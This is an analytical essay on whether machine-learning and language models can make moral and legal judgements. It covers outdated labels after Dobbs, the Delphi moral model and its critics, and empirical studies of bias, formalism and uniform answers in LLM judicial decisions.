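Datasets can also preserve decisions that no longer stand. In *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) discuss a disputed paper on predicting Chinese prison terms. They warn that if a court annuls a conviction, the dataset may still record the defendant as guilty.

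US abortion law shows how a label can change. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects a right to choose an abortion, within limits. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), it held that the Constitution gives no such right, leaving the matter to elected representatives. The correct legal label for the question "Does the US Constitution protect a right to abortion?" therefore changed from 1 (yes) after *Roe* to 0 (no) after *Dobbs*.

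Imagine a training set with 20 cases that raise this question, 19 from the years of *Roe* and one from after *Dobbs*, and nothing in the facts to show the date. If the model gives all of them the same probability *p*, the loss is

L = −[19 log *p* + log(1 − *p*)],

which is lowest when *p* = 19/20. The model would be 95 per cent confident of the answer that the Court has rejected.

Adding dates would help once there were enough later cases to learn from, but the first case after a change would still be a problem. Information about the judges might help with that first case. Valvoda and colleagues describe work by Katz and colleagues, who predicted US Supreme Court decisions with 70 per cent accuracy from details such as the date, the judges' names and the lower court's decision. Changes in the Court's membership might have given such a model some indication of how *Dobbs* would be decided.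 The model would have been forecasting how particular judges vote, without reasoning about abortion or the Constitution.

The new label is legally correct but not obviously a moral improvement. People who agree with *Roe* will prefer the old labels, while people who disagree with it will say the old labels were always wrong. The 0 also doesn't mean that the Court found abortion immoral, because *Dobbs* left that judgement to others. Updating a dataset keeps it in line with the law, but makes it morally better only if the law has improved.

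This problem would rarely appear in the popular European data, because the European Court of Human Rights hardly ever overrules itself. A later study of precedent, *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (2024), leaves out overruling.

### Is consistency a defence?

One reply to the objection is that following past decisions has moral value of its own, because it protects people's expectations and treats like cases alike. This applies especially to lower courts. A trial judge who disregarded *Roe* in 1990 because she thought abortion was wrong would have been abusing her position, even if she was right about abortion.

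This seems correct about judges, but it applies less to outcome prediction models, because fitting past outcomes differs from following precedent. Whether a precedent binds later courts depends on which court decided it and whether it still stands, while training mostly counts examples. *Dobbs* displaced half a century of contrary decisions, but in the formula above it has one-twentieth of the weight. A model can also learn patterns that no precedent supports. Leins and colleagues cite evidence from several countries of demographic bias in legal decisions, and a model that reliably repeated this bias would be consistent in an undesirable way.

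The reply is also little help to a supreme court that is considering whether to overrule one of its own decisions. Consistency is a reason to keep the decision, but the court has to decide whether that reason outweighs the harm of keeping a bad precedent.

### Giving a model the new law

A user of a current model can put *Dobbs* or an amended statute into the prompt, or let the model search for it, without retraining the model or waiting for new cases to accumulate. This is a serious answer to the backward-looking objection, and some evidence suggests it works. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, the strongest models gained the most from being given the law currently in force, with scores rising by up to 0.45 points on questions about amended law and 1.35 points on questions about repealed law. *NitiBench+* also warns that when questions are built from old decisions, scoring models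 against current law mixes up poor reasoning with changes in the law.

Without such help, models may fall back on the older law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 answered every question correctly in two sets of ten on settled Indian contract law, but only seven of ten in a set that included amendments from 2018. The sets are small, and the questions in the last one may have been harder. The problem can persist even when the model is given the amended law. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) cites a finding from LawShift, a test built around amended statutes, that leading models kept reasoning from outdated legal concepts.

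A model also has to work out which earlier law the new document replaces. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the full text of US Supreme Court decisions that explicitly overruled earlier ones. GPT-5 correctly named the overruled decision in 71 per cent of 236 examples. When the researchers named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one, it wrongly answered "false" 55 times. It did much better on decisions since 1954 than on those before 1882. Newer models may well do better, but the text stated these answers plainly, and most changes in moral standards are less explicit.

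Models can also make the opposite mistake of relying too heavily on the prompt. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) altered legal documents in misleading ways, such as changing the date a law took effect. The models they tested tended to accept false information that looked authoritative, and larger models were more prone to this. A user who supplies a repealed statute by mistake could therefore get a confident answer based on it.

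A model that handled all these documents perfectly would be up to date, which removes much of the objection in cases where the law has already changed. But having the current law is not enough to work out when the law ought to change. Just before *Ivey v Genting Casinos*, a model with the current English criminal law in its prompt would have applied the *Ghosh* test of dishonesty, which was legally correct at the time. Lord Hughes rejected the test largely because it excused people with warped standards. A model trained only to match facts with outcomes could not produce that argument, but a general language model might, since its training texts can include dissents and academic criticism as well as judgments.

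## Can models learn morality from ordinary people's judgements?

Courts sometimes decide badly. An alternative to training a model on court records is to ask many people about everyday situations and train it on their answers. Researchers can repeat this whenever attitudes change, without waiting for a court to overrule itself. Some legal standards, such as the English test of dishonesty, also refer to ordinary people's views, so a model that predicted those views might be useful to a court even if the views were mistaken.

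### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, a language model that takes a short description of a situation and returns a moral judgement. For example, it returns "wrong" for killing a bear, "okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "wrong" for killing a bear to please a child.

The researchers trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection they made from five existing datasets. The largest, Social Chemistry, took its situations from two Reddit forums (including "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour), the advice column Dear Abby and a set of short stories. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, then wrote rules of thumb, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5 a.m. The other datasets contain stories in which a character acts well or badly, social media posts that may be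 offensive, pairs of actions to rank, and simple moral scenarios. The examples come in three formats:

| Format | Example | Number of examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free-form | "exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child": "It's wrong" | 1,164,810 |
| Yes/no | "we should not pay women and men equally": "No, we should" | 477,514 |
| Relative | Which is more acceptable, stabbing someone "with a cheeseburger" or "over a cheeseburger"? The former. | 28,296 |

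The Norm Bank has about 1.7 million examples, but far fewer separate judgements. The researchers used templates to turn one judgement into several examples, such as a statement, a question and a version with more background. They made many of the yes/no examples by reversing a rule of thumb. Social Chemistry supplies most of the Norm Bank but has only 292,000 rules of thumb. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a later article in Nature Machine Intelligence, describes the crowdworkers as primarily educated, white and based in the United States.

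The simple scenarios come from ETHICS, a dataset that Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values*. It has five parts: justice, deontology (duties), virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Delphi's training data included only the short commonsense scenarios. When Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi 100 further training examples from the justice part, which concerns impartiality and what people deserve, it got 55.6 per cent of the ordinary test questions right and 43.3 per cent of a harder set. (Each question was a group of four similar cases, and the model had to get all four right.)

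The ETHICS researchers chose commonsense scenarios that would not divide people, and left out dilemmas such as mercy killing and capital punishment. This makes the labels much easier to defend. But a good score on these scenarios is weak evidence that a model can judge hard legal cases, where informed people disagree.

### What a perfect fit would give

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, criticise Delphi and similar models. (Valvoda and Cotterell, who later co-wrote the position paper on automating judges, are among the critics.) They describe the training objective as minimising

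−Σₙ log *p*(*j*ₙ | *s*ₙ),

or something similar, where *s*ₙ is the text of a situation, *j*ₙ is a person's judgement of it, and *p* is the probability that the model gives to that judgement.

Suppose seven out of ten people call a situation rude and three call it okay. If these are the only possible answers, and *p* is the probability the model gives to "rude", the loss is −[7 log *p* + 3 log(1 − *p*)], which is lowest when *p* = 0.7. A model that fit the data perfectly would therefore give the same spread of answers as a poll of the people who supplied the data, taken when they supplied it. As with court outcomes, the loss doesn't measure whether those people were right.

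Delphi returns only one answer, though. If that is the most probable answer, the user will see "rude" every time and won't learn that three people in ten disagreed.

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir gave Delphi standard questionnaires about morality in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022). Its answers were sometimes inconsistent, but they tended to reflect the moral principles associated with its annotators' demographic groups, as one would expect of a model trained on those annotators' judgements. The "ordinary people" in this research are therefore a fairly specific group.

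In the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi gave the right answer to 92.8 per cent of new questions from the Norm Bank, against 60.2 per cent for GPT-3 and 79.5 per cent for GPT-4. Both GPT models are now old, and neither was trained on this crowd's judgements as Delphi was. GPT-3 reached 82.8 per cent when the prompt included some examples, so some of the gap probably came from unfamiliarity with the task rather than a lack of moral knowledge. The "right" answer here is whatever crowdworkers accept, so the score doesn't measure whether the crowd was right.

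Delphi also made mistakes that the crowd would not have made. It rated practising the drums as okay at 12:15 but rude at 12:30, and it rated genocide as okay "if it creates jobs". Better models might avoid such errors, but the main objections from Talat and colleagues would apply even to a model that made none.

### Missing context and mixed judgements

Delphi judges situations from descriptions of a few words. Talat and colleagues argue that these leave out context that a moral judgement may depend on. They cite a study in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when acting in virtual reality than when reading about them. Short descriptions can also be ambiguous. For example, stabbing someone "with a cheeseburger" could mean that the cheeseburger is the weapon or that the victim has one.

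Delphi does respond to context in the text. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of added detail and found that the detail always moved Delphi's judgement in the same direction as people's. The size of the change also matched in 74.5 per cent of cases. But this doesn't help if the description omits something important. A one-line account of the man who got off a London bus without paying might not mention that he believed the bus was free. Current models can read a whole case file, which removes much of this problem, although somebody still has to choose what goes into the file.

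Talat and colleagues also object that many of the judgements aren't moral ones. Delphi's output was "bad" for drinking soy milk if one is allergic to soy, which is unwise but hardly unethical. Its output was "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee if one is Mormon, which is a religious matter, and for drinking coffee if one is pregnant, which is a medical one.

The 2025 article defends a broad approach by citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent distinction between moral norms and social conventions. This is a reasonable defence of including rudeness, but not of including allergies. It would also be of little use in court, where the differences between rude, foolish, cruel and dishonest conduct can decide a case. A label of only "bad" does not show which of these the annotator meant.

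### From describing to prescribing

According to Jiang and colleagues, Delphi is descriptive because it predicts what people judge to be wrong, not what is wrong. Talat and colleagues think that a model which generates moral judgements can't avoid prescribing, because a moral judgement is a claim about how people ought to act. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports the dominant moral views in many countries without endorsing them.

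However, a survey reports how many people in which country disapprove of something, while Delphi's output is simply "It's wrong". This problem with the form of the output could be fixed, because a model could produce a description such as "About 70 per cent of these annotators would call this wrong". Talat and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they say that any model for this task must be normative.

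Their argument about how people are likely to use such a model is stronger. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi to the public, initially billing it as a "moral machine". Visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from it. The website gained a disclaimer within days and, soon afterwards, terms that users had to accept. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi is for research only and that treating its answers as binding would require further arguments, which they don't give. A court that decided a case by the model's answer would need such an argument, regardless of the disclaimer.

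### Is the majority right?

Talat and colleagues consider it a category error to treat moral questions like guessing the weight of an ox. The average of many people's guesses can be very close to the ox's true weight, which a scale can confirm, but no measurement can settle a moral question. They point out that hostility to Roma people is common in Europe and that in some areas most people share it. A model trained on judgements from those areas could learn the prejudice as the correct answer.

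Jiang and colleagues reply with a similar example, guessing the number of marbles in a jar. They suggest that if there are objective moral truths, combining many people's judgements may bring us closer to them. If morality is a human construction, the combined judgements are a first approximation of what people have constructed. They take no position on which view is correct.

The marbles reply depends on what sort of mistakes people make. Suppose each of 101 people independently has a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes/no question correctly. The majority will then be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. A larger crowd makes the majority more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. A widespread prejudice can push people's chances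 below half, and people who share a prejudice don't make their mistakes independently.

Jiang and colleagues accept that crowds have shared biases. They trace their method to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for principles behind people's moral judgements. Rawls meant the considered judgements of competent people, a more selective source than crowdworkers. In 1971 he argued that moral theory must "work from both ends", so that principles of justice and common opinion can correct each other.

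To look for bias, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the statements overall, and with 6.07 per cent of those about socio-economic groups such as poor or homeless people. Some of these disagreements may reflect how the world is rather than how it should be, because the overall figure fell to 0.2 per cent when the researchers used "should have" instead of "have".

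Jiang and colleagues tried two corrections. For one, Delphi+, they asked crowdworkers to correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 questions from users of the website, many of them about race, gender or other identities. Disagreement with the rights statements fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent.

The other correction, Delphi-Hybrid, adds explicit moral principles, and works roughly as follows:

1. It splits a situation such as "mass genocide for greater good" into parts and also rephrases it.
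2. It collects Delphi's judgements of the whole, the parts and the rephrasings.
3. It adds judgements from rules based on ten principles of the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill".
4. It looks for the largest set of judgements that do not contradict each other, giving some more weight than others, and takes a majority vote among them.

The hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged questions and 2 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. Both differences are modest. The correct answers to the difficult questions were again decided by majority vote, this time among five annotators.

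These corrections seem sensible, but they give up part of the appeal of learning from examples, which Jiang and colleagues favoured partly because it limits the influence of researchers' own values. To correct the crowd's judgements, they had to choose a standard (the Universal Declaration), decide which topics needed more data and pick a set of principles. They say that using Gert's principles is not an endorsement and that other principles would also work. But anyone who wanted to use such a system to decide cases would have to defend a particular choice of principles.

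### Debate and accountability

Talat and colleagues also object that moral views develop through debate and dissent. Many people once accepted slavery, and others had to argue against it. A model trained on opinions from one moment contains the results of past arguments but gives people no way to continue them.

The 2025 article cites this critique as an example of a different view, that morality is too individual and personal for anyone to build into machines. Jiang and colleagues respond with evidence from law, anthropology and psychology that different societies agree on a good deal. This evidence supports using crowd judgements for clear cases such as murder. But it doesn't address the point about debate, since people can agree widely and still be wrong, as Talat and colleagues' example of slavery shows.

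Talat and colleagues make a related objection, that people's conflicting judgements cannot all belong to one consistent moral system, so a model trained on a diverse dataset would be self-contradictory. In an earlier and stronger reply, Jiang and colleagues say that moral philosophers routinely start from inconsistent intuitions and work towards consistent principles. They are right about the method, but Delphi has no step for doing this, as they partly concede.

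Finally, Talat and colleagues ask who is responsible for the model's judgements. A crowdworker is responsible for calling a noisy neighbour rude, but has no control over how a model later uses that answer. The model can't take responsibility, and its developers can say that it only reflects public opinion. A person who lost a case because of such a judgement would have nobody to argue with. English jurors don't give reasons, but they are identifiable people who have heard both sides, and a court can hear an appeal against their verdict.

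### What carries over to law?

The case for using such a model is strongest when a legal standard refers to ordinary people's views. The clearest example is the test of dishonesty in *Ivey v Genting Casinos*, which applies the "standards of ordinary decent people". The predictions of a model of public opinion could be evidence of those standards, but not of what the defendant believed about the facts. The law makes ordinary people's views relevant here, which is part of the argument that Delphi's developers left out.

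Delphi would still be the wrong model for this. Its annotators were mostly American and were not asked the legal question. The wording matters because people can think something very wrong without calling it dishonest, as may have happened in the Honesty Lab survey. A suitable dataset would need a representative sample of people in England, careful descriptions of what the defendant knew, and the word "dishonest" itself. The model should also report the expected share of people on each side, because a single answer would hide a close split.

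Even then, the models would be predicting people's immediate answers, whereas jurors hear the evidence and argue about it. The predictions would also be difficult to use, because Lord Hughes says that judges must not define dishonesty for a jury, and telling jurors that most people would call the defendant's conduct dishonest comes close to doing so.

Differences in moral language between domains are another obstacle. In *What Does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, Liscio and colleagues (2023) compared how models represent moral language in about 35,000 tweets from seven domains. They assume that a word can signal different moral concerns in different debates. Their domains were all on Twitter, and moral language probably differs more between Reddit and a courtroom. In some areas of law, "harmful" and "just" have technical meanings that no sample of everyday opinion would reveal.

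Ordinary people also judge lawbreaking differently from how a court must. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi struggled with potentially unlawful acts. Delphi's developers thought that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, but were less sure about emergencies, or about someone who steals money to feed hungry children. Many people would forgive the theft. A judge might too, but would have to ask whether the law recognises an excuse, and could show sympathy in the sentence rather than the verdict.

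Other standards fall between the two. A good model of public opinion would help a court apply "evolving standards of decency" only if the phrase refers to current attitudes rather than moral progress. "Reasonable care" is similarly unclear, since it could mean the care people generally expect or the care they ought to take. Comparing models with lay views of reasonableness tests them only on the first meaning.

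Popularity is the wrong test for many human rights because they exist partly to protect people from the majority. A prisoner who complains of degrading treatment should not lose their case because most people don't care how prisoners live. Delphi did worst on the rights of the poor and homeless, who may have few other protections.

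## How do current language models decide morally charged cases?

Delphi was a research model, but lawyers and judges mostly use general models such as GPT and Claude. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, surveys suggest that most US federal judges already use AI tools in some way. One appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy.

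To study how language models decide, researchers usually write several versions of a case that differ in one detail, such as how likeable the defendant seems, and check whether the decision changes. The result is easy to interpret when everyone agrees that the detail shouldn't matter, but when people disagree, it can look like either bias or good judgement.

### A war-crimes appeal

In 2016, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which US federal judges decided an appeal from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave the appeal to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

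The experiment varied two things. The defendant came across as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and precedent pointed either towards or against the lower court's decision. This makes four versions of the case. To measure the effect of sympathy, one compares how often participants upheld the decision in the two versions with a sympathetic defendant and in the two with an unsympathetic one. The effect of precedent works the same way. As CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) notes, law students had also taken part in the experiment, so there are two groups of people to compare the model with:

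| Who decided | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal judges | None detected | Large |
| Law students | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | Strong | No |

Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked. They call it "a formalist judge, not a human judge". A formalist judge decides by the stated rule or precedent and sets aside sympathy and other outside considerations.

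The result for the judges is less certain than the table suggests. Posner and Saran count 31 judges, so only about eight decided each version, and one judge deciding differently would change the share on either side of a comparison by about six percentage points. A real effect of precedent could easily go undetected. The precedent was also weak, according to a summary of the experiment reproduced in *Decision-making* (Bownds, 2017). Judges could therefore give it little weight without defying the law, and a model that gives it a lot of weight may be overestimating its force.

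Running a model many times makes its result more precise, but only for this one case and this one portrayal of a defendant. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

### A car accident in the wrong state

Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism*, used newer models and a case about a car accident. It repeated an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2022), in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

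Klerman and Spamann told some of the judges that they sat in Wyoming and others that they sat in South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. If the accident happened in Nebraska but both parties live in Kansas, a Wyoming court would apply Nebraska law, while a South Dakota court would probably apply Kansas law. The researchers also varied the states' roles in the accident and which party was more sympathetic, making eight versions in total.

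Surprisingly, Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered. An earlier draft, Klerman and Spamann (2021), described the evidence about rules and standards as stronger, so it is unclear how much difference the rule made.

GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro made no errors in any version, although some other models sometimes departed from the law as the judges had. Posner and Saran see a trend towards perfect formalism as models improve. This makes GPT-4o's formalism seem less likely to be peculiar to one old model, though two cases are weak evidence of a trend.

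This study counts a decision as an error if it departs from the researchers' reading of the law. That is a fair way to score decisions under the Wyoming rule, but it is more doubtful under the South Dakota standard, where, as *Silicon Formalism* accepts, judges who depart from the obvious reading may be using the discretion the standard gives them. GPT-5's perfect score under the standard therefore shows that it always agreed with the researchers' reading, but not how it would handle words like "cruel" or "dishonest", where informed people disagree about the right reading. Deciding which state is most closely connected with a car accident is also hardly a moral question.

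### Biased judges or rigid models?

One reading of these results is that the judges did badly. In the war-crimes appeal, they treated a sympathetic defendant better than an unsympathetic one on the same legal question. GPT-4o treated the two alike, as equality before the law seems to require.

Posner and Saran favour the other reading, that the judges used a moral discretion the models lack. In a passage quoted by Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, they say that the apparent weakness of human judges is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have morally or socially bad results. They also point out that GPT-4o decided almost exactly as the students did. Unless students are better judges than professionals, they argue, GPT-4o must be worse.

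The argument about students seems weak. Students would be worse judges overall, but it doesn't follow that they are worse in every way they differ from judges. They could be much worse at running a trial and still be better at ignoring whether they like someone.

What made the defendant sympathetic also matters. Many people would accept remorse as a reason for a lighter sentence, but few would accept a pleasant manner. Neither has much to do with whether a lower court applied the law correctly. To find out whether judges were exercising moral discretion, researchers would have to vary these traits separately and check whether the judges responded to remorse but not to a pleasant manner.

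The car accident provides some evidence for each reading. The 2021 draft reports that many judges awarded full compensation even when the applicable law seemed to cap the damages. They may have thought it unfair to leave an injured person with part of the loss, which would be a moral reason that a judge could defend. However, *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) reports that judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to follow the older rule about the place of the accident. Habit or misunderstanding seems a more likely explanation for that than a moral reason. These 61 judges also showed no sympathy effect, which is a problem for both readings of the first experiment, since judges may not usually be swayed by sympathy at all.

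In the lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner described a gap between how judges justify their decisions and how they reach them. He thinks models learn the "official story" from published opinions, not what really moved the judges, which would explain the models' formalism. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because general models also learn from novels, journalism and a great deal of argument about unjust laws. Their developers may also have trained them to believe that someone playing a judge should follow the law.

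Judges' discretion is also much harder to defend if they can exercise it only by hiding it. A judge who departs from a rule for a good moral reason should usually be able to state that reason, so that the losing side can challenge it on appeal. A good reason might be that the cap would leave a claimant unable to pay for her care, rather than that the judge disliked a party.

Posner and Saran suggest that whether the model is a better or worse judge may depend less on progress in AI than on old questions in legal philosophy. That seems right as a claim about what a good judge would do, but whether models are formalists in general is an empirical question. Both of these experiments gave the models a precedent or a legal test to follow. Other studies have asked models to make judgements where the law gives little more than a single word as guidance.

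### What counts as reasonable?

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions about reasonable amounts to 26 models and 500 people. The questions come from many areas of law and include how long a police traffic stop should take, how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, and how many hours a 12-year-old can be left at home alone.

The researchers asked each model every question 20 times. The models and about half the people gave the reasonable amount, and the other people gave the ideal amount. The models had to answer with only a number, without reasoning, and neither the models nor the people received facts about a particular case. All the models date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models may answer differently, and so might these models if they could reason first.

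Patel and colleagues conclude that the models broadly track people's judgements. For example, three statistical tests found no significant difference on how late a building project can reasonably be, or on how many inappropriate comments a coworker can make before someone should report them. The models' answers differed more on some other questions. These are the median answers for six of them:

| Question | People | Models |
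| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Time an employer can stop a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

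The paper says that none of the models' medians is wildly different from the human one. This is hard to reconcile with the answers on immigrant detention, where a randomly chosen model answer would be longer than a randomly chosen human answer about 94 per cent of the time.

Patel and colleagues suggest that the models may lean towards the government and companies. They chose the questions for other purposes, though, and say that this finding is preliminary. The detention result has another possible explanation. US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and requires it to detain them during that time. The models may have drawn on this rule, and most participants may not have known it. The instructions asked for the "legally reasonable" amount, so an answer based on the statute arguably fit the question. But if a court wanted to know what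 ordinary people consider reasonable, the models' answer would be badly misleading.

The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of men, white people, people aged 45 or over and people with a bachelor's degree. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same pattern of answers, the average was 0.706 for people with a degree and 0.687 for people without one. These differences are small, and the researchers tested their significance on thousands of simulated pairs of respondents. Simulating more pairs can make almost any difference statistically significant, so a larger survey would be better evidence.

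### Why does a narrow spread matter?

Averages hide how much people disagree. Patel and colleagues measure the spread of answers by the median absolute deviation,

MAD = median |*y*ᵢ − *m*|,

where *y*ᵢ is each answer and *m* is the median answer. If people's median for a traffic stop is 12 minutes and the MAD is 3, about half of them gave an answer between 9 and 15 minutes. A MAD of 0 means that at least half of all the answers were identical.

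| Question | MAD, people | MAD, models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of a permit to demonstrate in a park | $75 | $0 |
| Unexpected extra costs on a $10,000 building contract | $500 | $0 |
| Length of a traffic stop | 3 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Chance that a company will pollute again | 25 points | 10 points |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 8 days | 60 days |

The models' answers varied less than people's, as measured by MAD, on 13 of the 22 questions for which the paper reports it. They varied equally on four and more on five. On detention, the models disagreed with each other far more than people did.

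The answers are strikingly uniform given that the models come from six companies. For a landlord's notice, nearly all of them answered 24 hours. Patel and colleagues say the models treat a standard like a rule. Some models may be reproducing an actual rule, since several US states have statutes that mention 24 hours. But the models also clustered at $50 for the permit, and it is less obvious what rule that could come from.

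*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases of rape and violence with those given by 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied significantly less. This is an advantage if the models' sentences are acceptable, because people who commit the same crime should not get very different sentences from different judges.

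For a contested standard, though, the spread of answers matters. If 60 per cent of the public thinks some conduct was reasonable and 40 per cent thinks it wasn't, a jury of twelve people picked at random has a 99.8 per cent chance (1 − 0.6¹²) of including at least one person who thinks it wasn't. Any jurors who disagreed would have to answer that person. Twelve copies of a model that always returns the majority answer would all give the same answer, so there would be no disagreement to discuss.

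The effect also builds up over many cases. If different people decided 100 such cases, about 40 would go against the majority view. This inconsistency is unfair to some parties, but it keeps the minority view in the case law, where a higher court might come to prefer it. If a model decided them all, the minority view would never win. The model would in effect turn the standard into a rule that no legislature or court had chosen.

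Asking several models may not guard against this, because, as Patel and colleagues point out, models learn from overlapping web data and by similar methods. If they all answered 24 hours, they could easily be making the same mistake rather than independently confirming the answer. Scoring a model against divided human answers is a separate problem, because the average of those answers isn't necessarily right.

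### Victims, doctors and prestigious companies

In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) found that models often respond to morally loaded details about people, although the experiments on formalism might suggest that they ignore them. Liu gave short scenarios to five models from 2025: two versions of ChatGPT 5 (Instant and Thinking), DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Liu aimed for ten valid answers to each version of a scenario and compared the averages with results from earlier studies of people.

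In one scenario, a student called Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. Lucia behaves the same way in both versions, but the models rated her as more moral and trustworthy when the classmate broke it. Their ratings rose by between 0.5 and 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.5 points when people rated her. This is a clear mistake, and it could matter in court, because suffering harm doesn't make a witness more likely to be telling the truth.

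A second scenario concerned sexual assault. People tend to rate a victim's character about a point lower if she had consented to some intimacy before asking the man to stop. Liu found no such penalty among the models, but the evidence is thin. Only the two versions of ChatGPT 5 gave usable ratings for both victims, and they gave each victim the maximum of nine points. Because the scale went no higher, the scores can't show whether these models would rate one victim above the other. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers about either victim.

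The study also varied the prestige of the people and organisations involved:

| What changed | Models | People in earlier studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An employer guilty of discrimination is a prestigious company | Damages 1.6 to 3.1 times as high | 3 times as high |
| The person who stole from patients is a doctor instead of a receptionist | Sentence from 3 months shorter to 13 months longer | 8 months longer |
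| The expert witness on the defendant's mental state is from Ohio State instead of Yale | Likelihood of a death sentence 0.1 to 0.6 points higher out of 10 | 1.5 points higher |

Liu treats all three as bias and concludes that the models generally showed less of it than people did. The expert's university is the most convincing example, because where a psychiatrist works shouldn't help to decide whether someone lives or dies. The others are more debatable. Patients arguably trust a doctor more than a receptionist, so a doctor who steals from them may deserve a longer sentence. A prestigious company is probably also rich, so a court may need to award more to deter it. A model that treated the doctor and receptionist alike would score as unbiased here, but some judges would say it had missed a morally relevant fact.

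The variation between runs is at least as worrying as the averages. In the discrimination case, Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded anything from $20 million to $325 million. Models seem to give similar answers when a familiar number is available, such as 24 hours, and widely varying ones otherwise.

### Changing details in real criminal cases

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested for bias on a much larger scale, using 1,100 real criminal judgments from China. They had legal experts identify 65 characteristics that should not affect the sentence, including details of the defendant or victim, such as sex and ethnicity, and of the procedure, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers changed one characteristic at a time, producing 177,100 versions, and asked 16 models to pass sentence.

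They looked for three problems:

- Inconsistency is how often the sentence changes when the characteristic changes. Some of this may be random, since a model can give different answers to exactly the same prompt.
- Bias is a change in a consistent direction, such as longer sentences for men.
- Imbalanced inaccuracy means that the model's sentences are further from the real ones for some groups than for others.

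A model can be biased against one group even if it is equally inaccurate for both. In an invented example from the paper, the real sentence is 150 months for both men and women, but the model gives men 100 months and women 200. This is biased against women, although the error is 50 months for each group.

To measure bias, the researchers fitted an equation that is roughly

ln(*months* + 1) = *a* × (*changed characteristic*) + (*a constant for each judgment*) + *error*.

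The constant accounts for everything else about the case, including how serious the crime was, so *a* is the effect of the characteristic alone. If *a* were 0.05 for male defendants, the model would give men sentences about 5 per cent longer than it gives women for the same crime.

Hu and colleagues found that all three problems were widespread across the models. Bias was stronger for demographic characteristics than for non-demographic ones, and slightly stronger for procedural factors than for factors related to the crime and the people involved. The last finding is unexpected, because few people would think to check whether a model gives longer sentences when a trial is broadcast.

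Models with more accurate predictions also tended to be more biased. This would make sense if a model that has learned to match courts' sentences has also learned their prejudices, but the researchers found only a correlation. Less consistent models tended to be less biased, perhaps because random variation obscures any consistent pattern. The most accurate or most consistent model is therefore not necessarily the fairest.

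GPT-4o ignored sympathy for a war criminal, as a strict formalist would, but these models changed sentences because of facts that the law treats as irrelevant. The kind of decision may partly explain the difference. GPT-4o had to decide whether to uphold a decision on appeal, and precedent determined the answer. A prison sentence can usually fall anywhere within a range, so an irrelevant fact can more easily shift it slightly. Models may be formalists when the law gives a definite answer and biased when it doesn't. Moral standards mostly don't give a definite answer, so the perfect scores on choice of law are a poor guide to how models would apply them.

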